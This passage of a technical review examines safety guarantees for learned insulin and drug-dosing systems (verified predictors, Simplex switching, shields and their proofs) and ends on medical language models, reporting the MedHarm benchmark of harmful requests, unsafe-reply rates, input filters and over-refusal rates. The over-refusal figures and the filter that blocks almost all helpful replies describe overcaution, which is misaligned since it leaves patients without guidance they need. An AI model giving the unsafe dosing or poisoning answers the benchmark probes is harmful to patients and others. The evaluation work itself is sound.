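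This happens because people take large doses of insulin just before they eat, and the meal then raises their glucose before the insulin can lower it. Meal records are often missing or unreliable, so the network attributes the rise to the insulin. Recording meals does not fully solve the problem. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* points out that the dose is nearly proportional to the carbohydrate in the meal, so it is hard to separate their effects.

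Kushner and colleagues fixed the problem by restricting the weights of a third network. Insulin enters the first layer only through weights that are zero or negative, and all later weights are zero or positive. More insulin can therefore only lower the first-layer values it feeds or leave them unchanged, and the later layers preserve that direction. The proof is a few lines long and holds for every input. The restricted network was about as accurate as the unrestricted ones, with an error of 46 mg/dL compared with 46 and 47 mg/dL.

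Other methods leave the designer more freedom. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes training with a penalty for violations and increasing the penalty until the network passes a verifier. The AI Clinician's developers had no such proof that their penalty was large enough. In *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (2022), Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues divided the input space into up to 2,000 regions and forced the network's output in each to stay within limits taken from a simpler model in which insulin always lowers glucose. When they raised the insulin in test cases, the largest change in the forecast in the wrong direction fell from 3.84 to 0.18. A penalty alone reduced it only to 3.81. The limits keep the network close to the simpler model but do not make it strictly monotone, so small violations remain.

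### Why a proved property is not accuracy

A network that always forecasts 150 mg/dL is monotone, because extra insulin never raises its forecast, and its forecasts never change too fast. But it would never trigger a suspension, so its rate of failure on demand would be 100%. The monotone network that Kushner and colleagues trained is far better, but its error was 46 mg/dL, compared with 56 mg/dL for simply repeating the current reading. With an error of that size, it could easily forecast 110 mg/dL for a patient who is heading for 65.

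A small average error is not enough either, because it barely reflects the cases that the override exists for. Only 0.11% of the samples that Bagheri and colleagues used were hypoglycaemic. If the forecast were wrong by 20 mg/dL on all of these and the overall error were still 3.03, the error on the remaining samples would be 2.96. The data may also understate how low patients' glucose falls. Bagheri and colleagues dropped 10 of the 30 simulated patients because their records contained impossible negative glucose values, but these may well have been the patients whose simulated glucose fell furthest.

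It would be better to prove directly that the predictor is right. One could try to write this as

for every input *x*: |forecast(*x*) − actual(*x*)| ≤ 10 mg/dL,

but nobody has a formula for actual(*x*). A verifier can only work with quantities that the network computes or the engineer defines, and the patient's future glucose is neither. It isn't even a function of the inputs. Suppose two people have had steady readings of 120 for an hour, with the same insulin and no meals. One goes for a run and falls to 65, while the other sits down and stays at 120. The network gives both the same forecast, which must be wrong by at least 27.5 mg/dL for one of them.

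An engineer can replace actual(*x*) with a simulator or a simpler model, as Sridhar and colleagues did, and then prove that the network stays close to it. The proof applies to real patients only to the extent that the substitute matches them. Measuring how well the substitute or the network matches real patients requires clinical data with enough episodes of low glucose to estimate the probability of failure on demand.

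### Which patients the proof is for

People differ in their response to insulin and in how quickly they absorb a meal. Bagheri and colleagues therefore mark each point in their safety case where the manufacturer has to choose whether to design for one patient or a population. The choice affects the training data, the thresholds and the input ranges. If the manufacturer retrains the network for each patient, it must rerun every proof, because a property that held for the old weights may fail for the new ones. A single network for all patients needs only one set of proofs, but a limit loose enough for every patient may be too loose to protect any of them.

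Another option is a statistical guarantee. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to show that a simulated system satisfies a property with at least a chosen probability, say 95%, when its parameters vary according to a chosen distribution. For an artificial pancreas, those parameters could describe the patient. The method works for systems too complex to verify exactly, but the remaining 5% could all be people unusually sensitive to insulin. The guarantee also holds only if the chosen distribution matches the people who use the device.

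Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, include the patient's parameters in the proof itself. Their network doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. If *c* is the current concentration and *r* the peak rise per unit of drug in a given patient, the network must satisfy

*c* + *r* × dose(*c*) ≤ safe limit.

The verifier Marabou checks this for every concentration up to the limit and for wide ranges of temperature, white-cell count, age and weight. A second proof, in the proof assistant Rocq, extends the result to any number of doses. When each new dose is given, the drug from earlier doses has passed its peak and can only decline. The new dose therefore cannot push the total over the limit, so the next decision also starts below it. The Rocq proof covers all permitted values of the patient's parameters, but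 Marabou must be rerun for each patient's values.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which Marabou checks exactly the property that the Rocq proof assumes. It works because the safe limit applies to a quantity that the model defines. The proof still depends on that model, which treats the body as one well-mixed volume and assumes an oral dose, although hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. If a patient's true volume is 20% smaller than the value in the proof, each dose raises the concentration 25% more than the proof allows for. The theorem's total also includes only the doses that the network gives, so it omits any drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug affects the first dose.

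Sirman and colleagues trained the network on only 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. A network that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy the safety property but leave the infection untreated. They present the work as a demonstration of method, and it is the more convincing of the two cases in that respect.

### How far the tools had come by 2026

An annual competition tests verification tools on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 3,618 problems, on networks ranging from a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. Two researchers built the second-place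 tool, vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code.

Glucose predictors are small by comparison. The larger network that Bagheri and colleagues tested has about 13,000 parameters, roughly as many as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the competition, where tools get 116 seconds per problem. The comparison is loose because those networks have 5 inputs and the glucose predictor has 36, but size alone should no longer prevent verification of a predictor like this one. Bagheri and colleagues also complained that no verifier could check a broad range of properties on recurrent networks, which are often used for glucose forecasting. Several tools now support recurrent networks.

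The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. On image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, the competition's leading tool, α,β-CROWN, failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% for the worst network. Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one, and some of its problems contain hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report false proofs. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the device rounds its numbers. Sirman and colleagues accept Marabou's answers as axioms, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate their whole proof. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by running a second, independent verifier, or by using one that produces a proof that a small program can check.

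The right property has also become easier to state. Version 2.0 of the competition's specification language, released in 2026, allows one property to refer to several runs of the same network, so an engineer can write the insulin check directly instead of combining two copies of the network by hand. The competition now has a monotonicity benchmark, but it uses the collision-avoidance networks. The competition's only medical problem set uses a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that screens questions to a medical chatbot. None of the scored benchmarks involves glucose or drug dosing.

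## Runtime monitors and shields for learned insulin controllers

Engineers complete proofs like those in the previous section before the device is used, and each proof covers one network over a stated range of inputs. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the system while it operates and can trigger the override. A shield is a runtime monitor that filters a controller's proposed actions before they take effect, so an insulin shield would check each dose before the pump delivers it. Developers can use a controller they cannot verify, provided they can verify the shield.

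### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s. In it, an unverified controller runs the system until a decision module switches control to a simpler, verified baseline controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) adapted the design to neural networks in *Neural Simplex Architecture* and tested it on several simulated systems, including an artificial pancreas.

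The module has to switch while the baseline can still prevent harm. A state is recoverable if the baseline, taking over at that moment, would keep the system safe from then on. If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the controller takes action *a* in state *s*, the module switches to the baseline whenever

*f*(*s*, *a*) is not recoverable.

In one of the simulations, the controller drives a small rover and the baseline applies the brakes. The rover needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, so at that speed, a state with an obstacle closer than 0.2 metres is unrecoverable even before the rover hits anything.

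An insulin pump's baseline controller can only stop delivery, and insulin already under the skin keeps lowering glucose. Phan and colleagues require glucose to stay above 4 millimoles per litre, or 72 mg/dL. Suppose the insulin already given will lower glucose by another 50 mg/dL. Stopping the pump at 130 keeps the patient above the limit, with a low of 80, but stopping at 110 is too late because glucose will fall to 60, even though 110 is a normal reading. The switch therefore has to come much earlier than in a pump that suspends at 70, and its timing depends on how much insulin is still active. The decision module simulates the patient with the pump off until glucose starts to rise, then checks the lowest value against the limit.

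In the original Simplex design, the baseline stayed in control until a person re-enabled the other controller. For a pump, that would mean many hours without insulin, which is itself dangerous. Phan and colleagues return control to the network once a simulation shows that the network would not trigger another switch in the next ten steps. While the baseline is in charge, the network keeps proposing doses, which the pump ignores, and a training algorithm penalises the unrecoverable ones.

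To test the retraining, they deliberately trained the first network too little. In 10,000 simulated runs, the module switched to the baseline in 250 of the first 400 and in none after that. They then ran the original and retrained networks without the baseline, from the same 1,000 starting states. The original proposed an unrecoverable dose in every run, after 217 steps on average. The retrained network completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without proposing one. Zero failures in 1,000 independent runs gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3% for starting states chosen the same way. The paper reports only 61 training updates, which is puzzling because the algorithm should update the network at every step the baseline is in control, which would be at least 250 updates.

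The simulated patient was also an easy test case. Three linear equations describe it, with no meals or randomness, and the controller can read the exact amount of insulin under the skin and in the blood. The decision module forecasts with the same equations, so its forecasts are always right. In a real patient, a state that the module classes as recoverable might not be.

A controller trained behind a shield can become dependent on it. In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues used two learning algorithms to train networks to balance a pendulum. When a filter replaced each unrecoverable action and the network learned only from the replacement, the trained network proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. When the network instead received a large penalty for each unrecoverable action, it proposed none. Learning only from the replacements gives a network no signal to avoid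 unrecoverable actions, so it relies entirely on the filter to block them.

### Controllers on unfamiliar patients

Real devices have no exact model of the patient. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured how a controller trained on one simulated patient performs on others. Lamp and Feng also worked on the artificial-pancreas safety case in the previous section.

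The study compares eight algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning, the compromise between penalties and hard blocks described for the AI Clinician. Each algorithm tries to limit a score that rises as glucose moves below 70 or above 180 mg/dL. Some, such as PPO-Lag, adjust a penalty weight to meet the limit, while others, such as CPO (constrained policy optimization), restrict each update so that the controller stays approximately within it.

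The simulator has 30 virtual patients, ten each of children, adolescents and adults, and can model each with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with a pump, or type 2 without one. Every five minutes, the controller recommends a dose of insulin, some food, both or neither. The pump's slow background infusion continues automatically. Kwon and colleagues trained each controller on one patient with one form of diabetes and tested it on the other nine patients in the same age group. The main measure is time in range, the share of time glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index also accounts for how far glucose strays, and lower is better.

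| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change, points | Risk index, training → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 → 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 → 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 → 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
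| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 → 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 → 20.0 |

For CPO, the loss amounts to about two and a half more hours a day outside the range. Seven of the eight controllers met the study's targets of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5 on the training patient, but all seven missed both targets on the unseen patients. PCPO never learned to control glucose, so its small gain means little.

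Training on one patient is a harsh test. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients are scarce, but a manufacturer would presumably train on many people and see a smaller drop. The first patient in each age group may also be easier to treat than the other nine, in which case even a controller trained on those nine would do worse on them. Training a controller on each patient in turn would separate this effect from the effect of moving to a new patient. Still, drops of similar size across seven algorithms are good evidence that a controller that meets a constraint in training will not automatically meet it on other patients.

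### How the shield filters a dose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield without retraining the controllers. The shield uses a neural network to forecast glucose for up to two hours after a proposed action. The network has learned a set of typical glucose curves, and it adapts to a new patient by finding the mixture of curves that best fits that patient's recent readings.

The controller gives each possible combination of dose and food a probability. What the shield does to those probabilities depends on current glucose:

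| Glucose, mg/dL | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | Favours rescue food, such as 15 grams of carbohydrate, and penalises every insulin dose |
| 60 to 80 | Switches the forecast check off and relies on the controller |
| 80 or above | Forecasts the result of the controller's most likely doses, each paired with every amount of food, and penalises any combination whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold |

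The 60 mg/dL rule does not use the forecast, so it still works when the forecast is wrong. The 80 mg/dL threshold is 10 above the usual 70 mg/dL limit for low glucose. The designers separated the two thresholds because small amounts of noise near the boundary made the shield repeatedly recommend rescue food. They accepted some failures on demand in return for fewer needless activations.

Two written rules partly cover the gap. From 70 to 180 mg/dL, the shield penalises all but the smallest insulin dose. Below a sensor reading of 70, the simulator rejects any dose, with or without a shield. Between 70 and 80, a patient whose glucose is falling can still receive a small dose without a forecast check. Between 60 and 70, the patient gets no extra dose, but only the controller can prompt them to eat.

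A penalty in this shield only makes an action less likely. If π(*a*) is the controller's probability for action *a* and *M*(*a*) is the penalty, the new probability is proportional to

π(*a*) × *e*^*M*(*a*).

For each algorithm, Kwon and colleagues chose whichever penalty of −5, −10 or −15 worked best on validation data. A penalty of −5 divides the odds of an action by about 148. Suppose a controller assigns a probability of 99% to a dangerous dose and 1% to a safe alternative. A penalty of −5 would still leave the dangerous dose with a probability of 40%, while −10 would reduce it to 0.4%. The penalty is therefore least effective when the controller assigns a very high probability to a dangerous dose, as it might well do with an unfamiliar patient.

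If the shield penalises every option equally, the penalties cancel and the probabilities do not change. Because the shield forecasts the effects of only the most likely doses, penalising them shifts probability towards doses it has not checked. Some of these unchecked doses could be large when glucose is above 180 mg/dL, where the cap on dose size no longer applies.

### What the shield improved

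The shield raised time in range for most controllers. The largest gains were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where PPO-Lag improved by 14.2 percentage points and CPO by 13.5, to 95.1%. In type 1 diabetes, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points, but the eight changes in their table average 4.5. The average is close to 6.1 only if CUP and PCPO, which both got slightly worse, are excluded. For type 2 diabetes without a pump, the best result is CRPO's 11.8-point gain. Its standard deviation is zero, which suggests that it comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three runs.

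They also tested a simpler, rule-based shield. It forces rescue food and blocks insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, blocks insulin doses when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a correction dose when glucose is above 250 unless at least 2 units of insulin are still active. The next table averages the appendix results for type 1 diabetes over all the algorithms except PCPO.

| | No shield | Rule-based shield | Forecasting shield |
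|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 78.8% | 75.7% | 84.1% |
| Low-glucose events | 11.9% | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| High-glucose events | 2.6% | 12.0% | 1.9% |

The rule-based shield reduced time in range for five of the seven controllers. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to a cycle of overcorrection, in which the shield forces a dose for high glucose, the dose overshoots and causes a low, the shield forces food, and glucose climbs again. Blocking insulin whenever glucose is falling below 100 may also withhold a dose that a patient needs before eating. The fixed numbers probably made matters worse, because the same limit of 2 active units applies to a 24-kilogram child and a 111-kilogram adult.

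But the rule-based shield removed 77% of low-glucose events, compared with 39% for the forecasting shield, and it left fewer of them for all eight algorithms. It would be the better choice for an override meant only to prevent hypoglycaemia. The forecasting shield looks better because the study also counts high glucose, which is reasonable for a system that controls glucose all day. PPO-Lag's risk index rose from 5.5 to 9.4 with the rule-based shield and fell to 3.9 with the forecasting shield.

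The poor result for the rules is consistent with the trial in which a pump's low-glucose suspension reduced night-time lows, because that pump stopped all insulin and never forced a correction dose. In this simulator, neither shield can stop the background infusion, so only food can help a patient who is already low. In the Simplex study, by contrast, the baseline could stop the insulin but could not feed the patient.

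Food works as a remedy only if the patient is awake and willing to eat. The main experiments assume that patients follow every recommendation the simulator accepts. When simulated patients followed only half of these recommendations, CPO with the shield still reached 80.8% time in range, compared with 83.4% at full compliance, but the shield's benefit for CRPO fell from 9.2 points to 2.9. These figures somewhat overstate performance because Kwon and colleagues tried four penalty sizes and reported whichever gave the highest time in range.

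A shield of this kind also cannot make up for a bad controller, because it only reweights the actions the controller proposes. PCPO's proposals were so poor that its time in range stayed at about 35% in type 1 diabetes. The forecasts also made the simulations 33 to 41 times slower, although that may be acceptable for a system that decides once every five minutes.

The forecasting shield intervened in 28% to 34% of decisions for the seven working controllers. We cannot tell from this how many were unnecessary. Researchers could find out in a simulator by returning to the same moment and delivering the dose that the shield discouraged, which is impossible with a patient.

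### What the theorem guarantees

Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about low glucose. It assumes a forecaster that rarely overestimates. For any action, over the whole forecast period,

P(forecast is never more than ε above actual glucose) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose ε is 10 mg/dL and the shield permits only actions whose lowest forecast glucose is at least 80 mg/dL. If the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL, actual glucose stays at 70 mg/dL or above. According to the theorem, any permitted action keeps glucose at or above that level with probability at least 1 − α.

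The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on which cases the probability covers. A developer would naturally estimate α by testing the forecaster on many proposed actions and counting the large overestimates. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals would cause low glucose, and the forecaster makes large overestimates for 5 of those and is accurate otherwise.

| | Blocked | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
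| Would cause low glucose | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The forecaster makes a serious error in 5% of cases, so α is 5%. But 5 of the 85 permitted actions, or 5.9%, do harm. The shield removes cases in which the forecaster correctly predicted harm and keeps all the cases in which it wrongly predicted none, so errors are more common among the permitted actions than among the proposals. In general, the harm rate among permitted actions can be as high as α divided by the share of proposals that the shield permits.

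The gap grows as the controller gets worse. If 60 of the 100 proposals were harmful and the forecaster still missed 5, the shield would permit 45 actions, and 11% of them would do harm. Both figures differ from the failure on demand, the share of harmful proposals that the shield permits, which is 5 out of 20, or 25%, in the first example. A developer could report that shield as "95% safe" even though it misses a quarter of the dangerous doses.

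The theorem would hold if the forecaster were reliable for each combination of patient and recent history. The shield uses only that information to decide, so the forecaster would remain reliable on the actions the shield permits. But test data contain few examples of any one combination, and reliability averaged over all of them doesn't establish reliability in each.

The same problem arises in conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out cases to set a margin that should cover a chosen share of new cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage can be far below the stated rate for cases selected as interesting. One remedy is to calculate the margin only from selected cases, which here would be the actions that the shield permits. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) shows that such a guarantee can be conditional on one case being selected, on how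 many are selected, or on exactly which ones are. A safety case would have to state which of these guarantees it relies on.

This remedy creates a further difficulty for a shield, because a new margin changes which doses patients receive, which changes their later glucose and therefore the forecaster's errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a "chicken-and-egg" problem, using the example of a pedestrian who reacts to a vehicle's new driving policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that an error bound calibrated under the old policy is not directly valid for the next one and needs an extra allowance for how far the new policy shifts the data. In the diabetes study, the forecaster learned from patients under the control of a CPO policy, but the shield used it with all eight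 algorithms.

### Whether the forecaster meets the condition

Kwon and colleagues set the margin at about twice the forecaster's typical error instead of estimating α. A margin of 10 mg/dL looks comfortable given the forecaster's root mean square error of 4.4 mg/dL on days held out from its training data, but the errors on unseen test patients, reported in their appendix, are much larger.

| Mean absolute error, mg/dL | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
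|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2 with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine groups, the average error is larger than the margin. These errors include underestimates, which do not threaten the guarantee, so α cannot be calculated directly from them. As a rough guide, if the errors were normally distributed around zero, the forecast for a child with type 1 diabetes would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 40% of the time at any given moment. Even in the best group, this would happen about 16% of the time. The theorem sets a stricter condition, because it requires the forecast to stay within the margin throughout the period.

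The shield therefore suffers from the same distribution shift it is meant to correct. Adapting the forecaster to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%. The shield still improved most of the controllers, which is possible because a biased or noisy forecast can rank a large dose as riskier than a small one even when both predictions are wrong. This improvement is useful evidence for the shield, but it is an experimental result that does not follow from the theorem.

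The shield that Kwon and colleagues tested also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem covers actions that the shield has checked and permitted. The tested shield can let a penalised action through, leaves some doses unchecked, and makes no forecast between 60 and 80 mg/dL or when it has too little history. Each of these differences has a practical justification, but together they mean the proof does not apply to the system as a whole.

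Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, built a stricter gate with a margin set by conformal calibration. If a proposed dose fails the check, the system searches for the largest smaller dose that passes and gives no dose if it can't find one. But the gate is off when glucose is high and rising, which is when a controller is likely to propose its largest doses, though fixed limits on active insulin still apply. Simulated adults spent 8.8% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, compared with 21.8% under a conventional controller. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also combines conformal prediction with a forecaster that adapts to hidden differences between systems, and discusses a version in which the margin changes with conditions.

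### Shields computed from a model

Classical shields give stronger guarantees because they do not learn their forecasts from data in this way. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to compute one from a written safety requirement and a model of everything that the environment might do. For insulin, the calculation would run as follows:

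1. Mark every state with glucose below 70 as unsafe.
2. Mark a state as dangerous if, whatever the controller does, some response that the model allows leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more states.
4. In each remaining state, permit only the actions that lead to another remaining state, whatever the patient's response.

By construction, the controller always has a permitted action, and no sequence of permitted actions leads to an unsafe state. The remaining states resemble the recoverable states in Simplex, except that Simplex requires one particular baseline controller to be able to keep the system safe, while here some safe sequence of actions only has to exist. The shield can also intervene less than Simplex, since it removes only the dangerous actions and lets the learned controller choose among the rest.

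Könighofer and colleagues emphasise that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". Suppose that in the model, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 30 mg/dL. The shield would permit a unit at 110, because the predicted glucose is no lower than 80. If the patient is more sensitive and glucose falls by 50, it reaches 60 even though the proof is still valid. An engineer can guard against this by assuming a larger possible fall, but a model that covers every patient on every day may rule out almost every dose. The model also has to be small enough to compute with. Current methods can handle billions of states, but a realistic patient model includes continuous quantities, such as insulin in several parts of the body, which an engineer must divide into steps or treat with more specialised methods.

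If the designers cannot rule out harm, they can add probabilities to the model and have the shield permit any action that keeps the risk within a limit. The total risk can still exceed that limit, even if the shield approves every action. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a risky action has a 10% chance of disaster, a safe one has none, and the total risk over four steps must be at most 10%. The shield permits the risky action at the first step because the controller could choose the safe one from then on. It permits the risky action at each later step for the same reason. A controller that takes the risk every time has a 34% chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴).

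The theorem for the diabetes shield has the same weakness, because it applies to one decision at a time. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 2,016 a week. Even if all the theorem's conditions held with α at 5%, low glucose could follow about 100 of them. Many of those decisions would belong to the same episode, but the theorem doesn't limit the number of episodes.

Classical shields rely on explicit assumptions that an engineer can check against clinical data. The insulin controller in *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh and Basu, 2026) also relies on explicit assumptions, but it does not need a detailed patient model. It keeps glucose within set bounds provided that meals and estimation errors stay below stated sizes. A doctor can judge whether a patient's meals are likely to exceed such a limit, but it is much harder to judge whether a neural network overestimates glucose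 by more than 10 mg/dL in an untested situation.

A shield also needs a plan for when a wrong model or a sudden disturbance leaves it with no permitted action. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed fallback, such as landing a drone, or the least risky action available. For a patient whose glucose is already heading below 70, that means stopping the insulin and raising an alarm so someone can provide sugar.

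### Learned controllers tried in people

The shielded controllers in this section have run only on simulated patients, but researchers have tested other neural-network insulin controllers in small trials. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a crossover trial in which a neural network kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established algorithm. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the algorithm. The network needed a sixth of the algorithm's computation.

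Another review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, describes AIDANET, which replaces a conventional control algorithm with a compact network that gives nearly the same doses. Six adults with type 1 diabetes used it for a week in daily life, and their glucose was below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time. In a later comparison with the original algorithm, 99% of the network's small doses differed by less than 0.032 units, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

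Observing six people for one week cannot reveal rare failures. But because AIDANET closely reproduces an existing algorithm, its developers can compare the two dose by dose on any number of recorded histories and investigate any large difference as a fault. A controller that has learned its own strategy has no such reference, because a difference from an established algorithm might be a dangerous error or the improvement its developers hoped for.

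## Refusals trained into medical language models

A language model that answers medical questions often relies on training to decline or redirect harmful requests, rather than on a separate component that checks it, as an insulin shield checks a controller. Here, a harmful request counts as a demand, an unsafe answer as a failure on demand, and a refusal of a harmless question as a needless activation. Because a model trained this way has no explicit rule that can be read or proved correct, nearly all the evidence about its refusals comes from sending it requests and grading its replies.

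### A benchmark of dangerous questions

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents MedHarm, a set of 1,100 requests that a model should refuse or redirect, with 110 in each of ten categories: poisoning that resembles natural disease, undetectable poisoning, deliberate overdose, lethal drug interactions, drugs for suicide or euthanasia, anaesthesia for illegal organ removal, drug abuse, chemical and biological weapons, drug-assisted sexual assault, and harm to pregnant women or fetuses. Language models drafted the requests, and people with a medical background discarded the implausible ones and rewrote the rest. About 40% have a professional framing, such as a toxicology report. These are hard to judge because a real toxicologist might ask something similar.

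Another language model grades each reply on four measures:

- The unsafe response rate is the share of replies with any unsafe medical content, even if it is partial or hedged. This is the failure on demand.
- The actionable harm rate counts only replies with concrete guidance, such as a specific dose, that someone could use to cause harm.
- Refusal adequacy scores whether a refusal prevents the harm and explains itself. A bare "I cannot help" gets half marks.
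- Safe helpfulness scores whether the reply leaves out harmful details but still gives useful guidance, such as advice to see a doctor.

The table gives results for some of the models, all in per cent.

| Model | Unsafe | Actionable | Refusal adequacy | Safe helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 | 1.5 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
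| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8 | 5.6 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Grok-4.3 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7 | 18.6 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Medical-Finetuned (medical) | 4.8 | 4.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B (medical) | 23.9 | 19.4 | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical (medical) | 61.2 | 47.5 | 51.0 | 48.1 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 61.8 | 53.5 | 38.5 | 37.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that runs on a single graphics processor, did better than three of the four commercial models. Three of the seven medical models gave unsafe replies more than 60% of the time.

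The averages don't show how unevenly failures are distributed across categories. Grok-4.3 gave unsafe replies to 75.5% of the requests about chemical and biological weapons, which accounted for 83 of its roughly 96 failures. Its rate across the other nine categories combined was only about 1.3%. About 13 of the 18 failures of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct concerned anaesthesia for organ removal. A model's overall rate therefore depends on how many requests of each kind the test contains, and MedHarm's equal shares were not chosen to match what people actually ask.

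### What an input filter changes

An input filter is a separate classifier that checks each request before it reaches the model. If the filter classifies a request as unsafe, it blocks the request and the user gets a standard refusal. Some systems check the model's replies instead, sometimes using written rules. Li and colleagues put three input filters in front of five models. The table shows two of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service.

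| | No filter | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | – | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Unsafe replies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe replies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe replies, OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Safe helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.2% | 1.3% | 50.8% |

Llama Guard nearly eliminated unsafe replies, but it also reduced safe helpfulness from 96.2% to 1.3%. The standard refusal contains no medical guidance, so every blocked request scores zero, and only 1.4% of requests got past the filter. Someone who asks about a lethal dose may be thinking of taking one. A well-trained model can refuse to give the dose and tell the person where to get help, but the filter stops it from replying.

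The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Without a filter, every model's safe helpfulness score is within three points of its refusal adequacy score, which suggests that the judge counted most refusals as helpful. Blocked requests scored almost 100% for refusal adequacy, even though the scoring rule allows only half marks for a bare refusal.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CARES*, propose a classifier that adds a safety reminder to a suspicious request and lets the model reply, instead of ending the conversation. This matters most in mental health, where, according to *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a badly handled refusal can add to a person's distress or discourage them from seeking care.

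The OpenAI filter blocked 46% of the harmful requests, but this prevented none of the unsafe replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only 11% of those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the filter and Qwen had failed independently, Qwen's unsafe rate would have dropped to about 11%. It dropped only to 18.5%, because the filter mostly caught requests that Qwen would have refused anyway. A safety case therefore cannot multiply the two failure rates, just as it cannot for doctors and the AI Clinician, whose failures also overlapped.

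Llama Guard also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 harmless medical exam questions, or 6.4% according to the paper's appendix. At the 7.4% rate, if one in 1,000 requests to a medical assistant were harmful, only about 1.3% of the blocked requests would be harmful.

### Refusals of harmless questions

MedHarm tests the models only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have an unsafe response rate of 0%. Other studies measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless questions. They report rates from 0% to 99%, depending largely on the questions.

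Refusals are usually rare on ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models in nine languages and found overall refusal rates from 0% to 0.44%, although GPT-4o refused 2% of questions in Zulu. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 mental-health conversations, only two of 20 models refused any conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6%, including questions about psychiatric medication, and Claude Fable 5 refused 0.5%.

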